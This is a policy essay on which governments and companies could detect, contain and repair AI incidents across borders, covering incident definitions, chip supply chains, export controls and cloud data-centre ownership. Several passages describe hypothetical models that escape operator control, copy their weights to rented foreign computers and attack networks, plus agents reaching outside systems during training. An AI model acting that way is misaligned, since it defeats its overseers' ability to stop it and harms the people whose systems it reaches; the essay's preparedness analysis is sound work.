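# Who Responds to an AI Incident: Global Rules and Layered National, Bloc and International Arrangements

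## The question and the terms it uses

AI incident response is the work that companies and governments do when an artificial intelligence system causes harm or escapes its operator's control. In 2025, a hacking group with links to China used Claude Code, a programming tool from the US company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that the model had run on rented computers in Ireland, and that the attack had disabled a power company in Brazil, leaving people without electricity. The US government has authority over the developer, and the Irish government has authority over the computers. The Brazilian government has authority over neither. Which of these governments is allowed to respond, and which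 is able to?

Who responds to an AI incident depends on whether building, running and using advanced models form one global system or can be separated into parts that a single state, or a bloc of states such as the European Union, could manage alone.

### Hazard, incident, emergency, crisis

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has published definitions for use across borders in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The definitions draw on a survey of more than thirty frameworks, standards and laws, and they separate actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property,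 communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. Incidents are also graded by severity. A death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure makes an incident serious. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

Suppose a model copies itself onto an outside computer and its operator can no longer switch it off, but nobody has yet come to harm. In the OECD's terms this is only a hazard, but waiting for harm would mean missing the time when action is easiest. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose immediate escalation (passing the matter to a higher level, such as from a company to a government or from one government to others) in three situations, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: when a model helps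 someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when its developer loses control of it, and when someone steals its weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model. The precedent comes from public health, where a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. For questions of response, it makes more sense to count loss of control as an incident too, so an AI incident here means any event in which an AI system causes harm or its operator loses control of it.

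Legislators differ on which incidents their laws cover, including in the EU and California. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short guide to the definitions, presents this flexibility as deliberate, since the definitions give regulators common points of reference while letting each jurisdiction decide which events to cover. Some AI incidents are also not cyber incidents. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that when a chatbot coaches someone through making a biological weapon, nobody has broken into a computer system. Officials who handle such a case under cybersecurity rules may call the wrong people and use the wrong plan.

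The words "emergency" and "crisis" are looser. Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, wants governments to agree in advance that an AI emergency is an extraordinary event, arising from the development, use or malfunction of AI, that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. He would include events in which officials only suspect that AI played a part, since proof may come late or never. That is sensible, but the cross-border condition is less so, because it makes every AI emergency international by definition. A flood confined to one country can be a national emergency, and an AI failure that shuts down one country's hospitals should qualify too. It seems better to use "emergency" for an incident that calls for faster or larger action than ordinary procedures allow, and "international emergency" for what Truby describes.

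A crisis is an incident or emergency whose effects have spread well beyond the system where it began and which leaders treat as exceptional. This definition draws on *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) from the London policy institute Chatham House. Their examples include a financial market that seizes up after a cascade of AI failures, and a model failure that reveals how little control people had. They expect such events to spread from one field to the next, as when a cyberattack sets off a market panic. They also argue that framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a threat that needs an exceptional response. Governments may therefore disagree about whether the same event is a crisis or a technical fault, which would make it harder for them to act together.

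### The steps of a response

The five steps of incident response are detection, reporting, containment, recovery and learning. They overlap in practice, and borders can hinder any of them.

Detection is difficult. Truby expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, with AI's role emerging only later, if at all. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which the early warning signs of most types of incident are visible almost exclusively inside AI companies, which have the least institutional incentive to report them, while the officials who could judge the harm never see the event that caused it. In the Brazilian example, engineers at the power company would see the grid failing, but only someone in the United States would see the instructions a user had typed into the model.

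Reporting gives that knowledge to someone who can use it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) sets out a national version, in which a developer notifies a government agency of incidents and the agency then helps change the developer's safety and security procedures. Such a scheme informs the developer's own government, but it does not determine whether the country where the harm occurs is also informed.

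Containment means stopping an incident from continuing or spreading. Responders can act at the source, by switching a model off or closing a user's account, or at the receiving end. Truby's list of measures includes slowing down high-risk AI services at the source and putting critical infrastructure under manual control at the receiving end. The difference matters because a country can put its own power grid under manual control without asking anybody, but it may have no way to reach the model.

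Gomez and colleagues distinguish four layers of recovery to judge whether an incident is reversible. They ask whether responders can contain the incident, restore control over the system, return the technology to its earlier state, and return society to its earlier state. The last question needs a separate answer because, after espionage for example, engineers can clean a network and replace every password, but the spies will still have read the documents.

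Learning, the last step, means investigating the cause and changing practice so that the failure does not recur. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, treats investigation and learning as part of the defence against larger events, and urges governments to build the capacity for both before incidents grow into society-wide crises.

Other writers divide the sequence differently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses detection, verification, threat neutralization, recovery and resilience. Verification, which means checking that an alarm is real, is a useful addition between noticing and reporting. But the paper leaves detection and verification undeveloped. It also acknowledges omitting international coordination, although it says copies of a runaway AI would almost certainly spread across national borders. Much of the field has the same weakness. Mengesha (2026),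 in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds plenty of work on testing models and limiting their use, but very little on how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments, none of which has authority over all the others, would act together once prevention had failed.

### Who has jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is legal authority over a person, a thing or an event. (The word can also mean a territory with its own laws.) A state can claim jurisdiction on several grounds. The oldest is territory. Ireland, for example, may regulate a data centre because the building is in Ireland. Another is nationality, which lets the United States regulate an American company's conduct wherever the company operates. According to the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), states in the past mostly claimed authority over people, property and acts within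 their own territory, and claims over their nationals abroad were relatively exceptional. Claims over events outside a state's territory have since become common, as people move across borders more and multinational companies multiply.

Such claims often rest on effects. Brazil, for example, may claim jurisdiction over an act committed elsewhere because it caused a blackout in Brazil. A government can also attach conditions to its market. The EU's AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. This approach still rests on territory, since the sale happens within the government's borders, but it gives governments with large markets influence over firms that have no presence there. It gives them much less influence over criminal groups or anonymous programmers, who don't seek access to the market.

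Several states can therefore have a sound claim over one incident, and sorting out those claims is slow even when the stakes are small. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a legal claim over a narrowly individual harm. The claim never went ahead, but it still raised hard questions about which courts had jurisdiction and whose law applied.

A state can also have a sound claim but lack the power to act on it. International lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. In the standard case, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* put in at Constantinople. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice found for Turkey. The judges held that a state has wide freedom to apply its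 law to events abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore in Turkey.

Brazil is in the position Turkey was in while the ship was still at sea. Its parliament can make it an offence to let a model attack a Brazilian grid, and its courts can convict the company, but its police cannot enter the Irish data centre. Brazil can still fine a local subsidiary, seize assets in Brazil, block the service on Brazilian networks, or ask the Irish and US governments for help. All of these may eventually work, but responders may have only minutes to stop an attack that is already under way.

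The states at the source may have duties as well as powers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which observed in an environmental matter that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad when the cause lies in its territory or under its effective control. The paper extends this principle to the development of AI. Even if courts accept the analogy, Brazil would have grounds for a legal complaint but would still be unable to shut the system down.

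### Stages, layers and the test of separability

A model passes through three stages. A company trains it in the development stage, data centres run it in the cloud deployment stage, and people use it in the access stage. People either reach a hosted model over a network while it runs on computers its provider controls, or download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves. Rules and responses can come from three layers of government: national (including the individual US states), bloc, and international.

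Gomez and colleagues ask whether containing each incident requires international coordination. One can ask a similar question about each stage, covering detection and repair as well as containment. A stage is separable for a given jurisdiction to the extent that the jurisdiction can detect, stop and repair a failure at that stage without relying on a foreign state or firm.

The phrase "to the extent" matters because separability differs between the three tasks and depends on how long one can wait. Suppose a hospital sorts its emergency patients with a model hosted by a foreign provider, and the model begins to misjudge heart attacks. Doctors will probably notice that something is wrong but not know why. The hospital can stop the harm on its own wards without foreign help, by disconnecting the model within the hour and having nurses sort patients again. It cannot retrain the model or protect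 patients in the next country who depend on it. If the model were open-weight and ran on the hospital's own computers, the hospital could also attempt the repair, provided it had the engineers, but it could not fix other people's copies. As an example of how time matters, a country that could replace a foreign provider in six months is in a fairly strong position in a trade dispute but a weak one during a blackout.

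Responding to an AI incident depends on people as well as machines, and a government with all the legal powers it needs may still not know whom to contact. According to Open Forum, most of the people Australia would need to diagnose and respond to an incident, including the major developers and data-centre operators, do not know the country's emergency management system.

### Two answers, and why neither follows by itself

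Global rules are common obligations on all states, or on all developers of advanced models wherever they are. The simplest argument for them is that one system needs one set of rules. An article in TIME calls AI a "borderless technology" and argues that if even one country builds human-level AI without proper safeguards, everyone may bear the consequences. It proposes an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. On this view, a country's own preparations offer it little protection if other countries lack safeguards.

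The rival answer is distributed preparedness, in which many jurisdictions hold their own capacity to respond, and agreed warnings and procedures link them without a common rulebook. If the parts are separable, each jurisdiction can prepare for the failures it can act on without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. Some of this is already happening. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that China, the EU and the United States are independently developing similar measures: risk assessments that depend on what a model can do, graded responses and rapid reporting.

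Both answers move too quickly from describing the system to prescribing how to govern it. A global danger need not have a global responder. Infectious disease, for example, is about as global as any system, yet each country runs its own hospitals and quarantines. In Mengesha's account, the International Health Regulations add a duty to pass on certain signals within a fixed time. The example partly supports both camps, since the work is local but the duty to warn is a global rule, though a fairly limited one.

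The argument that separate parts can be prepared separately has a different flaw. Two countries might each have a regulator, data centres and a legal power to shut models down, and still suffer failures at the same time because their banks had built on the same model. Wilkinson and colleagues count dependence on a handful of providers among the systemic risks of AI, and imagine a simultaneous failure across the major ones that takes down banking, healthcare and food distribution around the world. Separate preparation can also go wrong without a shared model. Mengesha warns that organisations that perfect their response plans in isolation may duplicate one another's work, adopt incompatible procedures, or leave a gap that each assumed another would cover.

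## Where advanced models are developed

Nearly all the companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are in the United States or China. Training one requires many thousands of specialised chips, and making those chips requires companies in at least five countries. Whether development looks like one global system or two national ones depends on whether one examines chip production or training, and on how quickly a stoppage at each stage could halt the work.

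### From chip-making machines to weights

Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. For the finest circuits they need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Japan supplies about 90% of the world's wafers, according to ORF's *The Global Microchip Conflict*, and is home to Tokyo Electron, a large maker of chipmaking tools. US controls restrict sales of the most advanced machines to China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, thinks China probably won't have its own such machines until after 2030. Few states have as much money or reason to replace ASML as China does, so others would presumably need at least as long.

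Fabrication, the next step, happens mostly in Taiwan. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It also does the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists this packaging as a critical component, alongside the processor and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that feed the processor data. Much of that memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. In an exercise for RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, US officials and industry representatives worked through a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan and found generally no good short-term options for dealing with the loss of chips. A new factory elsewhere would replace only part of Taiwan's industry, which has more than 300 companies covering everything from design to testing, according to the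 Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

American companies dominate chip design. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. Huawei, China's leading designer, is the best test of whether another country could replace them. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch's estimates. Even this output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's top chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

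The gap is narrower for running a finished model, which often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. Epoch thinks the two companies may be level on memory speed per dollar. A country that struggles to train a frontier model may therefore still be able to run one.

Data centres are the easiest link to move. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that after the US restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. This took only a few years, so a country with electricity, money and access to chips can probably become a host fairly quickly. Matching the largest American sites is harder. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of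 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's tally of an Epoch AI database. A narrow count of frontier developers might include five companies, all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. A wider count would add China's leading AI companies. Epoch AI counts six of these, which together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. European developers, such as Mistral in France, train on a much smaller scale. A newcomer would need experienced staff as well as chips, and could hardly assemble both during an emergency.

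Training produces the weights, which anyone who has them can copy, unlike anything earlier in the chain. Replacing a chip factory takes years and training a model takes months, but copying the weights takes perhaps hours. The US once planned to require export licences for certain weights. In November 2026 it formally removed that category from its export rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

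### Shares of the world's computing capacity

Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, up from about 70% at the start of 2019. China's share was about 15%, down from about 20%. They also put China's share at about 40% in early 2022, but suspect that gaps in their data may explain the jump. Germany, Japan and France, which traditionally led in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles, according to Epoch AI.

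In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records and China's own chip production that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Pilz and colleagues had put China's share at 15%, but they counted supercomputers in place on a given date, while Epoch added up the chips each country had received, so the difference does not show that China is falling behind.

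Chinese figures may also be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat them as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque and the figures include only verified systems. Smuggling makes the total even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If the median is right, China had about two million H100-equivalents, or about 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. That share falls between the other two estimates.

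There is only a rough figure for the EU. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, puts the EU's share at under 5%.

These shares mostly describe where machines are, not who controls them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

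### What export controls can do in an incident

As of late November 2026, the US bars Nvidia from selling China its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin, but allows sales of an older chip, the H200, to vetted Chinese customers. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions that include a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half of what Nvidia ships to American customers.

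Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. Beijing has also restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Two days later, a new rule took effect that BIS (2026) had issued to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the operator starts using them for such customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote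 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Congress may soon tighten the restrictions further. By early December, its leaders had agreed to attach three more bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

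None of this would help much on the day of an incident. Suppose a developer in Shanghai lost control of a model that had begun attacking foreign networks. The US could refuse to sell the developer any more chips, but the model would keep running on the chips the developer already had. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so even a long embargo might make no difference. The new rule on renting comes closest to direct intervention, because it covers machines in use. But it works through licences and penalties, and companies that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence. It also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it would not apply to a model belonging to a San Francisco company.

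Over several years, export controls can affect who is able to train frontier models, but their power is limited. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that researchers recently found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the researchers are right, four years of controls made advanced chips harder to get but did not stop Chinese developers from obtaining them.

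Export controls could help responders indirectly. BIS now expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Nvidia says it will require some cloud providers outside the US to use technology that tracks where its chips are, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In an emergency, investigators might be able to use this information to work out which data centre to call, but not what its computers were running.

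### Why outsiders rarely see failures in training

During training, and while only the company's own staff use a model, there are no customers to notice strange behaviour and complain, so the detection asymmetry that Gomez and colleagues describe is greatest at these stages. If the developer rents computers from a cloud provider, the provider might notice unusual network traffic but would probably not know its purpose.

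Rules that depend on market entry may not apply during development. A company that trains a model in California and uses it only to write its own software has not put that model on the European market, so the EU may have little authority over it. The model could still reach systems in Europe. Developers often give agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) network access during training and testing, and in several incidents in 2026 such agents got into outside systems. The first person in Europe to notice might be a server administrator who sees odd log entries and cannot tell that they came from a training run on another continent.

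Outsiders often lack even basic facts about training. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, audited the 4,000 open-weight models that its users had downloaded most as of May 2026. Its paper, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, reports that developers seldom disclose which chips they used. The researchers who found signs of Blackwell chips examined the weights instead, but this method works only after a developer has published them, so it can't be used during training or on models that a company keeps private.

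Large data centres are easier to observe. Epoch, for example, could estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from outside. But a foreign government cannot tell from a capacity estimate whether the site is training a new model or running an old one, let alone whether something has gone wrong.

Inspections or reporting duties could give governments a better view, but both leading states have reasons to resist international requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. They also argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home.

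### Applying the test of separability

The United States comes closest to passing the test for models that its own companies train. Its government can order a developer to stop, and can enter the building if the machines are on American soil, as most are. The developer's staff can then try to repair the model on chips they already have. Dependence on Taiwan matters little here, because stopping a training run requires no new chips. Detection is the weakest part, since officials may learn of a failure only if the company tells them, but Congress could address this. If a training run in Shanghai went wrong, however, the US government would need the Chinese government's help to detect or stop it.

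China is in a similar position with its own developers but faces some added complications. If a Chinese company trains a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, Beijing can order the company to end the run, but if the company has lost control, someone in Malaysia may have to cut the power. Recovery could also take longer in China if an incident destroyed or disabled hardware. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions.

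The EU can stop training on its own territory, but it has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and hosts little of the most important training. When a frontier model is in California or Shanghai, the EU depends on foreign companies or governments to detect, contain and fix problems. It has some influence through ASML, because the Dutch government could block exports of the company's new chipmaking machines. That would reduce the supply of chips in later years but would not interrupt a training run already under way.

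Brazil has even less influence, because it has no frontier developer and no equivalent of ASML. As with the attack on its power grid, it can act only where the effects are felt. Building its own capacity would still leave it dependent on Washington, because the November rule added licence requirements on advanced chips for Brazil and four other countries, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

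Malaysia has no frontier developer, but it hosts data centres that foreign developers use. If someone told Malaysian authorities which data centre to shut down, they could do so within hours, perhaps sooner than the US or Chinese government could arrange it.

### Interdependent supply and the power to stop

In July 2026 China's government itself appealed to interdependence, denouncing American chip restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The description is accurate as far as supply goes. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, more than the world stock that Stanford HAI counted. If TSMC stopped work, developers would quickly fall short of the chips they had planned on. They could still use the chips they already had, so suppliers mainly have power over how fast development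 grows.

The suppliers are also less independent of the United States than their locations suggest. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and maintenance of chip-making equipment for China. If that pressure works, the United States will partly decide what the Netherlands and Japan export.

The claim that two states hold the power to stop development is closer to the truth for incident response, because nearly all frontier training takes place in companies that answer to one of them. But neither government can halt training in the other's country, and their relations over the technology are poor. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect, with their disputes over chips still unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A third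 country that wanted to prepare for a failure in training would need a working contact in each capital.

Even these powers depend on the weights staying with the developer. If someone copies the weights to computers in a third country, neither government can stop the model by giving orders at home.

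## Cloud deployment and who can shut a model off

A government can shut down computers on its own territory, but this seldom stops a hosted model, because the provider can usually run it elsewhere. Stopping it everywhere requires the provider's cooperation or an order from a government with authority over the provider.

### The path of a request

Suppose a nurse in São Paulo asks a chatbot about a drug dose. The chatbot's developer is in San Francisco and runs it on computers in Ireland rented from an American cloud firm. The question travels from the hospital's network through a Brazilian internet operator to the developer's interface, the software that checks the nurse's account and screens the text. It then goes to the Irish data centre, where the model writes an answer. The answer returns through the interface, which gives the developer a second chance to block the exchange.

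| Where the request is | Who holds records | Who can block it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and internet operator in Brazil | The hospital may log the text; the operator can log the connection | The hospital, the operator, or the Brazilian government through either | Brazilian |
| Developer's interface | The developer can log the account, the question and the answer | The developer, or the US government through it | US, plus Brazilian because the user is there |
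| Data centre in Ireland | The cloud firm can log which customer used which machines and how much data moved | The cloud firm, on its own or on Irish or US orders | Irish and EU, plus US because the cloud firm is American |

The internet operator can see that the hospital contacted the developer, but encryption hides what the hospital asked. Brazil can therefore block the whole service more easily than a single dangerous request. Some states go much further and suspend public internet access. *閉鎖、停電、紛争*, Belson's review of internet disruptions for the network company Cloudflare, describes how Uganda's regulator ordered mobile operators to do this two days before the presidential election of January 2026. Traffic through the country's internet exchange fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. A similar order would cut most Ugandans off from a dangerous foreign model, along with nearly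 everything else online, but the model would keep running.

Cloud firms can see who rents their machines but often not what those customers are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that cloud firms use virtualisation, which divides a physical machine among several customers, partly to isolate themselves from the customers' work. The firms keep control of the network even when a customer rents a whole machine, so they can disconnect a model even if they cannot tell what it was doing.

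Investigators would normally go to the developer to find out what the nurse asked. But the developer may not have the text, because some business contracts prohibit keeping it. If the developer owns the data centre, as Google does, one company holds both the developer's and the data centre's records.

### Where the data centres are and who owns them

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to work out which countries control the computers that run AI. They asked how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies made the chips. They examined three American, three Chinese and three European cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the global market.

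The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. They used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to record which AI chips each region offered, a method that the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* sets out. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running models, not to training them. The US had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

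Ownership is much more concentrated. American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. American companies therefore ran at least 61 of the 106 regions outside the United States, and non-European companies ran at least 21 of the EU's 27. If sovereignty requires domestic data centres run by domestic companies, only the US, China and a handful of European countries in the census had it.

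The chip test is even harder to pass. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford data, puts American chipmakers' share at over 95%. This is presumably a share of regions, because the researchers recorded which chips were available but not how many.

The other figures have the same limitation. The EU has one more region than the United States but far less computing capacity. The OECD's *AI compute* now automates the method and uses smaller units, but it still can't show how many chips a site has. The census also leaves out companies' private clusters. It shows more reliably which governments have a data centre they could order shut than how much computing a shutdown would stop.

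*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses investment as a rough stand-in for computing power, to allow for differences in size between data centres. It draws on public reports of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, which is probably too low because Chinese data are scarce. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, so a foreign official who traced an attack to one of those sites might not know which company to call.

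### Reading data, keeping a service running and stopping it

Control over data is different from control over a service, though discussions of sovereignty often treat them as the same. For the nurse's hospital, data protection determines who may read the question and the answer, but not whether the hospital can keep using the model if a foreign company or government wants to cut it off, or whether anyone can stop the model if it goes wrong.

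The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is mainly about access to data, and requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data are stored abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) note in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* that Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can have a similar reach, and that scholars think China's National Intelligence Law does too. In an incident, US investigators could use the CLOUD Act to get records from an American cloud firm's data centre in Ireland without going through the Irish government, but the act does not empower them to switch off a model there.

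Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, companies may send personal data outside the EU only on certain grounds, such as a Commission finding that the receiving country protects data adequately. A foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, although the company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. An American cloud firm in Ireland could therefore face a US demand for logs that its lawyers think EU law forbids it to meet. A day of legal argument over those logs could matter a great deal during a fast-moving incident.

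A country might have excellent data protection and still lose the use of a model overnight. If a hospital encrypts its stored records and holds the only keys, the cloud firm can't read them, but it can still close the hospital's account. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors point out that the US and Chinese governments could also deny cloud services to people or organisations under sanctions.

Cloud firms have responded with "sovereign cloud" services, which promise customers more local control. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many governments now want full control of operations and governance, as well as local data centres and strong security, and that some require majority local ownership. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under this label. It finds that the services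 give countries more control over infrastructure and data, but often "reconfigure" their dependence. For example, a local company might run the data centre but still rely on the American firm for software updates.

The EU may soon write degrees of sovereignty into law. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which was still a proposal when the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for its members, was updated on 18 November. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* expects adoption in late 2027 and describes four levels of assurance for cloud services:

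- Level 1 requires providers to store and process data on infrastructure in the EU.
- Level 2 adds proof of independence from non-EU countries and openness about where the software comes from.
- Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, although the Commission could recognise some foreign providers.
- Level 4 requires full control over the software supply chain, without interference from any non-EU country.

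The levels cover service interruptions and loss of operational control as well as access to data, according to TGCOM24's *L'Ue vara il piano su Cloud e IA*. That makes the proposal more relevant to incidents than a pure data-protection law. But the Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) argue that the Commission calls dependence on foreign providers a matter of sovereignty but regulates it as an information-security risk. They expect the act to preserve the status quo. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* notes that the act would not bar American firms outright, and that only 15 of the 120 points used to score bids purely favour European bidders.

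For incident response, the proposal would mostly help public bodies keep their services running. The EU doesn't need European ownership to stop a model running in Europe. An Irish official with the right legal power could order an American firm's data centre in Ireland to shut the model down, whoever made its chips.

### When one of three governments orders a shutdown

Suppose the San Francisco developer runs its model in Ireland, Japan and the United States, and the Irish government orders the cloud firm to shut it down in Ireland. The firm stops the machines, and any answers in progress are lost. If the developer has set up automatic rerouting, as a large one probably would, new requests go to Japan and the United States within seconds or minutes. The nurse in São Paulo may notice only a short delay. Users in Dublin may also notice only a short delay, because the order covered the machines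 in Ireland and not the people using them.

To keep the model away from Irish users, the government would also have to order the developer to refuse them, or order internet operators to block the service. Some users would get around either measure by making their connections appear to come from another country. Unless the shutdown order covered the weights, they would remain on disks in the Irish data centre, and the developer could quickly restart the model there once the order lapsed.

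Some requests could not be sent to another data centre. If a German hospital's contract kept its patients' data inside the EU, for example, its service would fail. Rules that keep data within a country or bloc make a shutdown more effective but an accidental outage worse. The remaining data centres might also lack the chips to handle the extra work.

In March 2026, war partly tested what happens when a cloud region is lost. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. According to Belson, Cloudflare's connections to Amazon's regions in both countries failed more often for several days. Evidently many customers had not arranged for another region to take over immediately.

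Ireland could stop the model altogether only if the developer withdrew it from all three countries or the US and Japanese governments issued their own orders. Japan would face the same difficulty if it acted first. The US government has authority over both the developer and the cloud firm, so with a suitable law it could order either to stop the model at all three sites. The cloud firm could still refuse or delay a shutdown abroad, particularly if the local government wanted the model to stay on.

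If the cloud firm refused the Irish order, the authorities could cut power to the building. That would stop the model there, but it would also stop the work of every other customer, possibly including banks and hospitals. The cloud firm can disconnect one customer without affecting the rest, so its cooperation is valuable even to a government that could act without it.

### An uncontrolled model on rented computers

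In that example, someone still controlled the model. Now suppose a model under test in California copies its weights to rented computers in Malaysia, pays with stolen card details and begins attacking foreign networks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scenario to show what governments should work out in advance, including who would detect the model and which agency would be responsible for it. It mentions that a government might need legal powers to gain access to the companies that supply computing power and to order a shutdown.

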